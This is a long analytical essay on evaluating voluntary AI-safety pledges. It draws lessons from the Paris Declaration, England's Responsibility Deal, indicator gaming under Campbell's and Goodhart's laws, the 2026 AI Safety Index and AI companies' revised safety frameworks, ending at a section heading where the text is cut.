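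The evaluator's best protection against confirmation bias is to write down her tests before she opens any files. She can send her client a dated list of the rival explanations, the evidence she expects from each, and how probable she thinks that evidence is. According to BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, contribution tracing, a version of process tracing with Bayesian updating, reduces confirmation bias by setting explicit criteria for collecting evidence and judging confidence. Some causes will come to light only during the work. She can add those to the list with the date, and ask a colleague who hasn't seen the files to set the probabilities.

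An evaluator also needs to choose companies carefully. If she studies only those that extended their bounties, she will miss the ones where staff wrote the same memo and the finance director still refused to extend the bounty. Those cases would help her judge how much weight to give a memo as evidence.

Witnesses exaggerate their own part in events, often sincerely. The World Bank used to date countries' economic reforms from its first loan for them, overlooking years of earlier work by the governments. An official who negotiated a pledge may likewise date a company's interest in safety from the first meeting at the White House. Evaluators can also overrate the people they focus on. In one experiment, people watched a video of a conversation, but each viewer could see only one of the two speakers. Most thought that speaker had played the larger part. An evaluator who interviews only the policy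 staff who handled the pledge is likely to overrate its effect.

White and Phillips see little or no value in directly asking a programme's beneficiaries what caused a change. It works better to ask about events, such as who raised the bounty in August, what the finance director objected to and what changed his mind. The evaluator should also ask engineers, salespeople and former employees these questions, and compare the answers with the dates on documents.

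Missing files are the hardest problem in evaluating AI companies, because the evaluator sees only what the companies hand over. If they give her a random tenth of the files, not finding a memo barely changes her confidence, as the table of probabilities shows. If they choose the files, finding a memo also means less, since a company that wants to please the White House will include the memo that cites the pledge and leave out the earlier budget. She can reduce the problem by asking for whole categories of files, such as every request for bounty money in 2022 and 2023, so that gaps are visible.

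Governments could make causes easier to trace when they write the commitment. The White House audit recommends that signatories report on each commitment, for example after six months, partly to clarify whether they did anything they wouldn't have done otherwise. Such a report would still come from an interested party, but the company would have to write it while the people involved still remembered the decision, and an evaluator could later compare it with the company's files.

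Even a successful trace doesn't give a precise estimate of the size of the effect, and according to the UK government's guidance, methods of this kind don't aim to. White and Phillips suggest using a rough scale from no discernible impact to high impact, and stating whether the programme was sufficient alone or only one necessary factor. Elmsley's commitment would rate as moderate impact because it was necessary for a launch in 2023 but not sufficient without the draft terms, and it may have been unnecessary by 2024.

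## How earlier non-binding pledges were evaluated: aid donors and food companies

An evaluator can learn why one company started a bug bounty in a certain month by reading its files, but a government that wants to know whether a whole pledge was worth negotiating needs a judgement about every signatory. Evaluators have tried to make such judgements for two voluntary pledges outside AI, one among governments that give and receive aid, and one among companies and other organisations in England.

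### Thirteen targets for better aid

For decades, donors tended to send their own delegations to the same poor country, set up their own project offices and follow their own accounting rules. In March 2005 more than 100 donors and developing countries endorsed the Paris Declaration on Aid Effectiveness to change this. They made 56 commitments under five principles. Recipient governments would set their own priorities (ownership). Donors would support those priorities through the recipients' systems (alignment) and coordinate with each other (harmonisation). Both sides would manage aid for results and answer to each other for their performance (mutual accountability).

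The declaration was a political statement without penalties. In the text, which the OECD publishes, its signatories accepted that reform would depend on factors such as high-level political support and "peer pressure". Unlike the companies that made the White House commitments in 2023, they also agreed how to measure their progress, using 12 indicators and targets for 2010.

The OECD monitored the indicators through surveys in 2006, 2008 and 2011, in which 34, 55 and then 78 recipient countries volunteered to take part. Because the OECD split some indicators in two and set no target for others, there were 13 targets in the end. According to the OECD's *Aid Effectiveness 2005–10* (2011), the signatories met one. The table shows seven of the 13:

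| Indicator | Target for 2010 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with a sound national development strategy | 75% | 37% |
| Aid to governments that appears in the recipient's budget | 85% | 41% |
| Separate offices that donors set up to run their own projects | 565 | 1,158 |
| Donor visits that donors made jointly | 40% | 19% |
| Aid that recipients may spend on suppliers from any country | More than 89% | 86% |
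| Countries where donors and government review each other's performance | 100% | 38% |
| Technical help delivered through coordinated programmes | 50% | 57% |

"One out of 13" is a poor summary because some targets were much further from their starting points than others. Among the 32 countries in both the first and the last survey, donors already delivered 49% of technical help through coordinated programmes in 2005, and they met the 50% target by reaching 51%. In the same countries, the number of separate project offices fell from 1,696 to 1,158. This counts as a failure, although the fall was 48% of what the target required (538 of 1,131 offices). A commentary from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, described the one success as donors keeping a promise to talk more to each other.

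The results also depend on which countries the OECD counted. Of the 76 countries it assessed in 2010, 37% had a sound development strategy, but among the 32 countries in both surveys the share was 52%. Many of the countries that joined later were middle-income, and some of those don't write such strategies. The OECD reported that the share had more than tripled since 2005, but it was comparing 45 countries with 76. Tracking the same countries throughout is safer, although they were volunteers too.

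The surveys were not meant to show whether the declaration caused any of the progress, and the OECD says they don't examine causes. Nearly every large donor had endorsed the declaration, so there was no obvious comparison group. The baseline also covered only one year. Some countries and donors had been reforming aid since the 1990s, and without figures from before 2005 nobody can tell whether the indicators improved faster after the declaration than before.

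### Did the declaration change anything?

The signatories had also called for an independent evaluation to run alongside the monitoring. *The Evaluation of the Paris Declaration* (Wood, Betts and colleagues, 2011) took four years and drew on more than 50 studies covering 22 recipient countries and 18 donor agencies. An independent team carried out each study, but the government or agency being studied managed it.

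The evaluators started with a theory of change in which the 56 commitments would lead to 11 intended improvements in aid, such as less duplication among donors, and those improvements would lead to development results. For each improvement, they judged whether a country was moving in the right direction, how fast, and how far it had come. They then asked whether the declaration had plausibly contributed, mostly using interviews, documents and other qualitative evidence. They looked for development results mainly in the health sector.

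The evaluators judged contribution instead of attribution, arguing that a political statement cannot cause change by itself. They evaluated the whole "campaign", meaning the declaration's commitments and the people and incentives it had brought together. This is a reasonable choice for a reform with so many participants. But it makes the findings less useful to a government deciding whether to sign another declaration, because some of the campaign began before 2005 and might have continued without the declaration.

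Wood and colleagues used "Declaration-style aid" for coordinated aid that follows the recipient's priorities, and explained that the label did not imply that the declaration had brought it about. Their strongest finding on development was that, in many country studies, such aid had contributed to better results in health. But the measures had started "either before or since 2005", so the finding is stronger evidence for the kind of aid the declaration recommends than for the declaration itself.

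The evaluators' main conclusions were mixed:

- Ownership had advanced furthest. Managing for results and mutual accountability had advanced least.
- Donors had mostly shown less commitment than recipient governments, although the declaration asked less of them and they had more capacity to change.
- The work of managing aid had not become lighter overall, and in a few cases it had grown.
- Aid reform had done little to give higher priority to the poorest people.
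- The declaration had made several "significant" differences, such as clearer standards of good practice and better partnerships. By "significant" the evaluators meant definite and verifiable, but not necessarily major.

The finding about donors is especially useful because it tests a step in the theory of change. Peer pressure was supposed to help make the declaration work, but the evaluators found that it was not yet an established part of how donors operated. If they had only counted targets, they would have learned that donors fell short but not why.

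The evaluation has several weaknesses. Participation was voluntary, and neither the World Bank, the largest aid agency, nor the European Commission took part directly. The evaluators covered donors in less depth than recipients. Governments that volunteer for a study and then manage it may be the ones that expect a good report. In the Philippines, for example, the country study found that the declaration had "contributed positively to aid effectiveness, overall", according to the OECD's summary. To check the work, the organisers hired Michael Quinn Patton, a former president of the American Evaluation Association, who had access to all the documents and data. He judged that the conclusions kept closely to the evidence. His audit is good reason to trust the synthesis, although the evidence itself lacked a comparison group.

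Defenders of the declaration can argue that its main result was a shared standard. Wood and colleagues write that competitive, uncoordinated aid was common 20 to 25 years earlier but had since become unusual enough to attract criticism. They also found ample evidence that people, especially in recipient countries, used the standards to back up demands for better practice. A text without penalties could plausibly matter in this way, because the weaker side in a negotiation can cite it. An evaluator could test this by comparing records of aid negotiations from before and after 2005 to see whether donors gave way more often once recipients could cite the declaration.

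### Looking for an effect on development

Later international meetings revised the Paris principles into four: country ownership, a focus on results, inclusive partnerships, and transparency with mutual accountability. The Global Partnership for Effective Development Co-operation monitors them. The number of recipient countries taking part rose from 46 in 2013 to 86 in 2017.

Gisselquist, Justino and Vaccaro compared this monitoring data with measures of growth, poverty, health, education, corruption and other outcomes. They report in *Why the Aid Effectiveness Principles are important for development* that they found no clear evidence of a systematic link. The abstract of their UNU-WIDER working paper, *Do the effectiveness principles matter for development?*, calls the relationship "tenuous at best" and gives shortcomings in the data as a key reason.

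Some of these shortcomings come from the indicators. One indicator for "focus on results" is whether donors use the recipient's framework for tracking results, which could just as well measure country ownership. Another is whether countries strengthen these frameworks, which is weak evidence that anyone uses them. The principles are also loosely defined, so it isn't obvious what a better indicator would measure.

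Even perfect indicators would not have solved the problem, because donors may find the principles easier to follow in countries that are already well run. The OECD's 2011 survey suggests that they do. In 12 fragile states, donors had 11 separate project offices for every $100 million of aid to the government, compared with four across all 78 countries. A strong correlation between following the principles and development could mean that development makes the principles easier to follow, and a weak one could hide a real benefit if donors tried hardest in the countries with the worst prospects. Growth and poverty also depend on many things besides aid, so they respond only weakly to changes in how donors behave.

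Gisselquist and colleagues point out that a lack of evidence for an effect does not prove there was none, and that several case studies suggest a link. They think the principles are valuable mainly as commitments that rally support for accountable and inclusive institutions, rather than for any impact that researchers can demonstrate worldwide. They may be right, but the same defence would work for any declaration, including one that changed nothing. It is persuasive only if its supporters name something that the shared commitments should change, such as how often donors override a recipient's budget, and then show that it changed.

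### The Responsibility Deal

The British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal in England in March 2011. Companies, charities and public bodies chose from a list of pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work. A supermarket might promise to cut the salt in its ready meals, and an employer might promise to install showers for staff who cycle. By 2015, 781 organisations had signed up. Each was supposed to publish a delivery plan and then report on its progress every spring.

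Andrew Lansley, then health secretary, said that working in partnership would secure "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation", as quoted in *Comparative institutional analysis for public health*. Defenders of AI pledges make nearly the same argument. Six health bodies, including the British Medical Association and the Royal College of Physicians, joined the early talks on alcohol but refused to sign. *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England* lists their reasons, including conflicts of interest, weak policies that suited the industry, and uncertainty about what would happen to companies that broke their promises.

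The Department of Health funded researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine to evaluate the deal, but had no say in the design of their food study. The deal covered the whole country, so the researchers had no untreated group to compare with the signatories. Instead they read each signatory's delivery plan and judged whether the actions in it would have happened anyway. Knai, Petticrew and colleagues applied this method to six food pledges in *Has a public–private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?* (2015) and to four physical activity pledges in *Getting England to be more physically active* (2015).

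For the food pledges, two researchers coded each plan separately and then compared their answers, and a third helped to settle disagreements. They changed the pairs from pledge to pledge to limit bias. The examples in the table paraphrase ones that the researchers wrote to illustrate their codes:

| Judgement | Example | Food (312 actions) | Physical activity (877 actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deal probably prompted it | A caterer will put 10% more vegetables in its dishes by a set date | 26% | 15% |
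| The deal may have prompted it | An employer already promotes exercise and plans to give it more emphasis | 37% | 34% |
| It had already happened or was under way | A company has been cutting the calories in its products for years | 37% | 52% |

The researchers used two further codes, one for plans that gave too little information and one for signatories that filed no plan. They counted an action as prompted by the deal if it was new or if the deal had brought it forward.

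Because the middle category is large, the results are best read as ranges. The deal prompted between 26% and 63% of the food actions and between 15% and 48% of the physical activity actions, depending on how many of the doubtful ones it caused. Even at the top of the second range, organisations were already doing more than half of the physical activity actions.

The most popular actions were often those the deal had done least to bring about. Of the organisations that signed the salt pledge, 46% planned to change their recipes, but the researchers credited none of those plans to the deal. About half of those that signed the pledge on calorie labelling in restaurants and cafés planned to show calories where customers choose their food, but the researchers thought the deal had motivated 4%. Under the pledge on active travel, 41% listed showers, changing rooms or lockers, and the researchers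 again credited none to the deal. Counting promises would therefore have overstated the deal's effect.

### What the sorting could not establish

The researchers judged what would have happened anyway from the signatories' own plans, which they took at face value. Knai and colleagues thought this made the deal look more effective than it was, since companies had no reason to play down their response to it. That is probably true of a company that presented an old plan as a new one. But a company can also make itself look good by claiming to have cut calories for years. The researchers would have classed its work as already under way, which would make the deal look less effective, so the direction of the error is uncertain.

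The coding also measured intentions. To find out whether organisations did what they had planned, the researchers needed the progress reports, and most were missing. When an organisation filed a report for 2014, the Department of Health's website overwrote its report for 2013. The remaining reports were often vague, partly because the questions were. On the calorie pledge, the department told signatories only that they "may wish" to compare their actions with what they had done before signing, and only one did.

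The sorting would have missed some kinds of effect. If a company had planned to drop a healthy product line but kept it because of the deal, the researchers would have recorded an action already under way. If a company did less because signing had satisfied its critics, as the imagined company Corrie did, its plan would not have mentioned it.

The deal may also have replaced a more effective scheme. From the early 2000s the Food Standards Agency, a government body, had run a salt programme of public campaigns and voluntary agreements with food companies. Knai and colleagues report that average salt intake fell by 16%. Companies that were already cutting salt in 2011 may have been responding to that programme. The salt pledge should therefore be compared with what would have happened if the earlier programme had continued, which the coding can't show. Urine samples from the population suggest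 that salt intake kept falling after 2011 but more slowly than before. The slowdown could be due to the weaker arrangement, or companies may already have made the easiest cuts.

The method also could not test Lansley's claim, which compared the deal with legislation, because the researchers compared the deal with no deal. A pledge that prompts a quarter of the actions on its list might still be preferable to a law that takes five years to pass, or it might keep that law from passing.

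The researchers separately reviewed whether the pledged actions would improve health if organisations carried them out, since an action can be additional and still have no effect on health. For food, changing recipes looked promising, but the pledges left out some of the most effective measures, such as marketing restrictions and explicit sugar targets. Most of the physical activity pledges offered people information or more choice, which does little by itself.

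The deal did get organisations to raise exercise with their staff and customers, at little cost to the government. More than half of the physical activity actions that the researchers credited to the deal came under the pledge to publicise official exercise guidelines, but publicising guidelines is an output. The signatories to the food pledges included major companies with a large share of the market, so even a few real changes to recipes could reach millions of people. However, the progress reports were too poor to show how many recipes changed. In *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018) set out to explain the deal's lack of impact in all four areas.

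### A billion units of alcohol

The government monitored one of the alcohol pledges itself. Companies had promised to help take a billion units of alcohol a year off the market by the end of 2015. (A British unit is 10 millilitres of pure alcohol.) The Department of Health's *Units of alcohol sold* presents its monitoring reports as an accurate estimate of the change since 2011. The department announced in late 2014 that the industry had already removed 1.3 billion units.

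Holmes, Angus and Meier (2015) argued in *UK alcohol industry's 'billion units pledge'* that the department should withdraw this interim evaluation because of its serious flaws. Holmes believed that up to 870 million of the 1.3 billion units came from a change in how the tax authority recorded beer, according to The Grocer's *Focus on alcohol p2*. If he was right about the full 870 million, the real reduction was 430 million units, less than half of the target. Even an accurate figure would have shown only that people bought less alcohol, which they might have done without the pledge.

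An article on the BMJ's blog adds that the drinks industry had intervened in the reporting of the data. Nobody knows whether this affected the result, but the lack of openness worried the public health members of the deal's monitoring group and contributed to several resignations.

### What evaluators of AI pledges could copy

The OECD's first survey recorded the situation in 2005, the year of the Paris Declaration, as a baseline for later surveys. The Responsibility Deal had no baseline, so researchers had to reconstruct one from plans that organisations wrote after they had signed. Before the next AI pledge is signed, its negotiators could ask each company to state, for each promise, whether it already does this, since when, what it has budgeted for next year, and which dated document proves it. A company that exaggerated its past record would lose credit for later improvement, while one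 that understated it would have to admit publicly to doing little. Companies would therefore have a reason not to distort their record in either direction, though some answers might still be dishonest.

**Sorting by additionality.** Evaluators could apply the Responsibility Deal method to AI pledges with a few changes. Knai and colleagues defined their codes for whole plans but reported shares of individual actions. It would be clearer to code each action separately, and to add codes for the effects that the original scheme missed:

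| Code | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New | The company had no such practice and no plan for one | Birling lets in outside testers for the first time |
| Sooner or larger | The pledge brought a plan forward or extended a practice | Elmsley extends its bounty to its AI model months early |
| Unchanged | The practice predates the talks and carries on | Ashdown keeps its outside testers |
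| Kept alive | The company would have dropped the practice | A firm cancels a plan to disband its safety team |
| Reduced | The company does less because it has signed | Corrie spends its testing budget elsewhere |
| Unclear | The records don't settle it | A blog post gives no dates |

The audit of the 2023 White House commitments would be a good place to try this, because the auditors published their evidence. For the roughly 220 points that companies did not receive by default, two raters could look up when each practice began and estimate a range for how many of the points the commitments might have prompted. OpenAI's bug bounty, for example, would initially be coded "unchanged". "Kept alive" and "reduced" would be the hardest codes to assign, because companies rarely publish what they had been planning to cut, so the raters would need budgets and interviews.

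The Paris Declaration provided for both monitoring and a separate evaluation. The OECD counted the indicators at regular intervals, and a different team studied why they had or hadn't changed. That team reported in time for the 2011 summit at which governments decided what should follow the declaration. By contrast, the department that negotiated the billion units pledge also announced its success. An AI pledge could follow the Paris model by naming a monitor, a separate evaluator, and a date for the evaluation shortly before the signatories decide whether to renew the pledge.

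Separate evaluators still depend on the monitor's records. The London researchers were independent of the Department of Health, but they lost a year of evidence when the department's website replaced the old reports. A pledge should therefore require the monitor to keep every dated version of each company's plans and reports, which costs almost nothing.

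## How scores rise without better conduct

If a monitor keeps every dated report, a company can't replace an old one unnoticed, but it can still write the next one to please whoever scores it. Raising a score without improving the conduct it is meant to measure is called indicator gaming. Social scientists had described the problem in two laws long before anyone scored AI companies.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was a teaching scheme in Texarkana that paid a private contractor according to pupils' test scores. The contractor taught the pupils the answers to questions on the test.

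The other law comes from Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England. In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975) he wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". British officials had found a stable link between interest rates and the amount of money in the economy, but it broke down when they tried to use it to control the money supply. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its better-known wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

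Goodhart's law suggests that published safety policies may have stopped being a good sign of a careful company once people began counting them. Campbell's law implies that the counting can also do harm, for instance if safety staff write policies in hours they used to spend testing models.

### Two ways to earn a point

Let *S* be a company's score, *C* the points it earns through its conduct, and *G* the points it earns through effort spent on the score itself, such as rewriting documents:

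*S* = *C* + *G*

If a higher *S* brings customers or praise, the company will do more of whichever activity raises it with less work. Suppose a safety team has 100 hours a month. Testing models earns one point for every 20 hours. Rewriting documents earns one point for every five hours, up to 12 points, when the documents are perfect.

| | Hours of testing | Hours on documents | *C* | *G* | *S* |
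|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scorecard | 100 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| After, same team | 40 | 60 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| After, with 60 extra hours | 100 | 60 | 5 | 12 | 17 |

In the second row, the score nearly triples while testing falls by 60%. In the third row, the scorecard leads managers to pay for more safety work, but testing only returns to its original level. If they paid for 200 hours, the team would run out of documents to improve and spend 140 hours on testing. A scorecard can therefore improve conduct, and it will do so sooner if it offers fewer easily earned points.

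A company keeps its promise if *S* reaches a threshold, *T*. When somebody else sets *T*, the company can only change *C* and *G*. A company that wrote its own commitment can also lower *T*.

### Vaccines, rankings and borrowed institutions

From 2000, Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines, paid governments $20 for each additional child who received a third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The governments supplied the counts. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared these counts with household surveys, in which interviewers ask families directly.

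Official figures from 51 countries showed 13.9 million additional children vaccinated by 2006, while surveys showed 7.4 million (uncertainty range 5.7 to 9.2 million). Gavi had paid out $290 million, but would have owed about $150 million based on the surveys. In the model's terms, about 53% of the reported increase was a change in conduct. Some of the rest was probably honest error, because a clinic can count a child twice by accident. The payments also did not cause all of the 7.4 million, since some countries would have vaccinated more children anyway.

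*The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2015) examined whether honest error could explain why official vaccination figures in African countries exceeded survey estimates. It compared a vaccine that Gavi rewarded with payments to the measles vaccine, which Gavi did not reward. After the payments began, official figures rose further above survey estimates for the rewarded vaccine than for measles. Careless record-keeping in general would have affected both.

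They found a different pattern in primary schools. When governments replaced fees with a grant for each pupil, official enrolment figures rose above survey estimates. The schools were misleading their own ministry, whereas with vaccines the governments were misleading a donor. An AI company could have either problem. A chief executive who reports that every model goes through safety testing may be repeating in good faith what product teams told her.

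World Bank staff changed the data behind the Bank's own *Doing Business* ranking, which ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a business. Governments cared a great deal about their position. In 2021 WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the Bank to investigate, reported that staff had altered China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from senior leaders. China ranked 78th, the same as the year before, and would have ranked 85th without the changes. The Bank's chief executive at the time disputed the findings about her. An earlier internal review had found irregularities in three other countries' data for the 2020 edition. Azerbaijan, one of the three, should have ranked 28th instead of 34th, so tampering can also lower a score. The Bank ended the ranking in September 2021.

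The ranking also measured the rules on paper, a problem that accurate data would not have solved. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015), in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, compared the legally required time for tasks such as getting a construction permit with the time firms reported. The legal time was a poor guide to the reported time. A government could climb the ranking by shortening a procedure that few firms followed.

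Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2013), in *Looking Like a State*, call the wider pattern isomorphic mimicry. Just as a harmless snake may have the colours of a venomous one, a government may copy the laws and agencies of a well-run state without acquiring the ability to make them work. Around 2010 Global Integrity, an American group that compared laws with practice, gave Uganda nearly full marks for its anti-corruption laws but only about half marks for applying them. This can happen without dishonesty, since officials may sincerely hope that the copied laws and agencies will come to work, and donors may fund them because they are what donors can see.

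### The AI Safety Index

This kind of mimicry is a risk for any scorecard that relies on company documents. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a good test case because it combines documents with several other sources. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment (6), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities (4), governance (4) and information sharing (10).

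The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and the results of outside safety tests up to 3 June 2026. They also sent each company a 35-question survey on matters that companies seldom publish, such as how they protect whistleblowers and what access they give outside testers. Seven experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades for each area, and then averaged the areas, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

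| Company | Average | Grade | Answered the survey | Has published a safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No | No |

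The letter grades make differences look larger than the numerical scores do. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the December 2025 edition to a C, but its average is only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the institute's text still gives it a C+ in one place. The institute also added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, which may account for part of any fall in scores.

The five companies that answered the survey hold the top five places, with a mean score of 1.83, compared with 0.58 for the rest. As with the transparency index, taking part may raise a company's score, and one of the 37 indicators is whether the company answered. xAI had taken part before but did not answer this time, and it dropped from fourth place to seventh. That is probably not the only reason for the drop, because reviewers also cited reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images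 of minors.

About eleven of the 37 indicators could rise with only a signature, a completed form or a better document. They are the five on voluntary cooperation, the four on safety frameworks and two on whistleblowing policies. The Future of Life Institute's web page for the index lists ways each company can improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort". It advises four companies to publish a full safety framework and three to publicise a whistleblower policy. Both steps could be useful, but a company could take them without changing any decision about a model. Other items on the list would be harder, such as removing the power of OpenAI's leaders to overrule its safety advisers.

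The panel makes the index harder to game than a list of yes-or-no questions, because a company can't write its policies to fit criteria that seven experts weigh in their own ways. Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but reviewers marked the company down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other cases. However, nobody else can repeat the grading. The institute keeps individual grades confidential and doesn't report how far the experts agreed.

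The experts may also be biased. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of them are known for serious concerns about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt. That may be true of some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework despite signing the Seoul commitments.

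Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. If he is right, the companies have begun to care about their index scores, which is when Campbell's law starts to apply.

### Documents and teams that exist on paper

A safety framework takes little effort to write. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, released an example framework for an imaginary developer, with sample wording and placeholders, and put it in the public domain. It saves time for companies that mean to manage their risks, but also for companies that don't. As good frameworks become easier to produce, a scorer learns less about a company from seeing one.

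The institute's survey shows how much a score can depend on the form of an answer. It asked whether each company had released the same version of its latest model that went through final safety tests. Google DeepMind chose the option for companies that had changed the model and described every change in its documentation. But it wrote in its comments that the summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro had not mentioned the changes, which it called very minor, and that it regarded an earlier model, 3.0 Pro, as its last new flagship for this purpose. A scorer who counted only the chosen options would have missed these comments. Google DeepMind deserves some credit for volunteering the information, and the institute for publishing it.

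Google DeepMind was also the only company to say it had fully implemented its safety framework. Anthropic and Meta said "substantially", and OpenAI said implementation was in progress. The institute could not check any of these answers. By then Google DeepMind's framework no longer contained a promise to pause, so there was less to implement.

Safety teams raise the same difficulty. The survey asked companies to name their technical safety teams, describe each team's work and give its size. Four companies described teams, but only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that worked on immediate product safety. Reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly higher grades for having dedicated teams at all.

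A team can have well-known leaders and still lack the resources it needs. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team had never received that share. An evaluator who asked in early 2024 whether OpenAI had such a team would have recorded a yes. She would have learned far more from the team's monthly computing budget, although the company could have declined to disclose it.

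### Four weaker promises

The institute's most serious finding was that four leading companies had weakened their own earlier promises about when they would stop. The table sets out the changes that it documented:

| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training or delay release whenever safeguards fall behind the model's abilities (2023) | Delay as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead (2026) |
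| OpenAI | Release only models that score "medium" risk or lower after safeguards (2023) | Halt development at the "critical" level until safeguards are specified, but possibly adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Put release or development on hold (2024) | No promise to pause (2026) |
| Meta | Stop development at the "critical" level (2025) | Develop with mitigations (2026) |

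The institute's entry for Google DeepMind makes the company's 2024 promise look firmer than it was. In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that if a model passed a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would put release or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. The company could therefore have kept its promise without pausing anything, but the institute's quotation stops before the "or". In version 2.0, the company wrote that its response "may involve" a pause. According to the institute, the promise was gone by version 3.0.

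The promise did get weaker, but from a lower starting point. Other parts of the framework became stricter. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version tracks some risks earlier and sets a higher security standard for misuse risk. A single grade for the whole document would not show that some parts became weaker and others stricter.

OpenAI added its clause about rivals in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's revision, and Google DeepMind dropped its promise in September 2025. Only Meta's change, in April 2026, came after Anthropic's, and that order doesn't prove that Meta was following Anthropic. The dates therefore don't support a simple version of one reviewer's claim that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

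Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further and said that companies now plan to release new systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. The documents show only that companies have given themselves more room to release systems when their rivals do.

Meta's grade rose from D to D+ in the same edition that recorded the loss of its "stop" rule. The company had also run more tests and published a more detailed framework, and the added detail evidently counted for more than the lost rule.

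### Anthropic's revision, scored twice

Anthropic's revision is the easiest to examine because the company published its reasons. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update yet to the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. The original policy, from September 2023, set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. If a model passed one, the company had to have matching safeguards or pause.

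Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, describes the old policy as a promise to reduce the risk from the company's own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

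Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that it is high either. Slower laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and stronger models existed by the time they ended.
- **Little government action.** Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act together.
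- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organisation RAND judges that the highest level of security for model weights is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The policy also argues that if the most careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who made the point more bluntly, seeing no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

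These are serious reasons, and a promise that a company knows it can't keep is not worth much. But Anthropic already faced strong competition when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing is expensive. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter writes that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. If so, the company had presented it as a promise that would survive this kind of pressure.

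To see how the revision affects a score, imagine a developer, Firle, whose conduct stays the same while its policy changes in the way Anthropic's did. The table applies the two texts to the same events:

| What Firle does | Under the old text | Under the new text |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps training without the required safeguards while a rival is level with it | Broken | Not broken |
| Does the same while it believes it has a significant lead | Broken | Broken, if a delay was needed |
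| Publishes no risk report for a year | No such promise | Broken |
| Publishes no safety roadmap | No such promise | Broken |
| Misses a goal in its roadmap but says so | No such promise | Not broken |

Suppose Firle keeps training without the safeguards, its rival is level with it, and Firle publishes its risk reports and roadmap on time. It has then broken the one promise in the table under the old text but kept both promises under the new text. Its adherence rises from 0% to 100%, although it did nothing different about the safeguards.

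The new text also adds some requirements. Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months, and in some cases an outside expert has to review it. An evaluator might reasonably think that these reports will do more good than a pause clause that was never likely to be used. She should then say so openly, and not present a rising adherence rate as evidence for that view.

Anthropic's record so far would probably look much the same under either version of its policy. The company says that when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, and that no developer had yet had to pause while others pressed on. It also says the old policy made it build filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it switched on in May 2025. Anthropic has an interest in giving this account, but it is plausible,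 and it is some evidence that the original promise changed conduct while the burden of keeping it was manageable.

Anthropic has said it could have kept its policy's old structure and defined the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. A company that did this would keep its pause clause and still earn the point on a scorecard that checks for one. Evaluators should watch for quiet changes like this at least as closely as for open revisions.

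### Defences and what they cost

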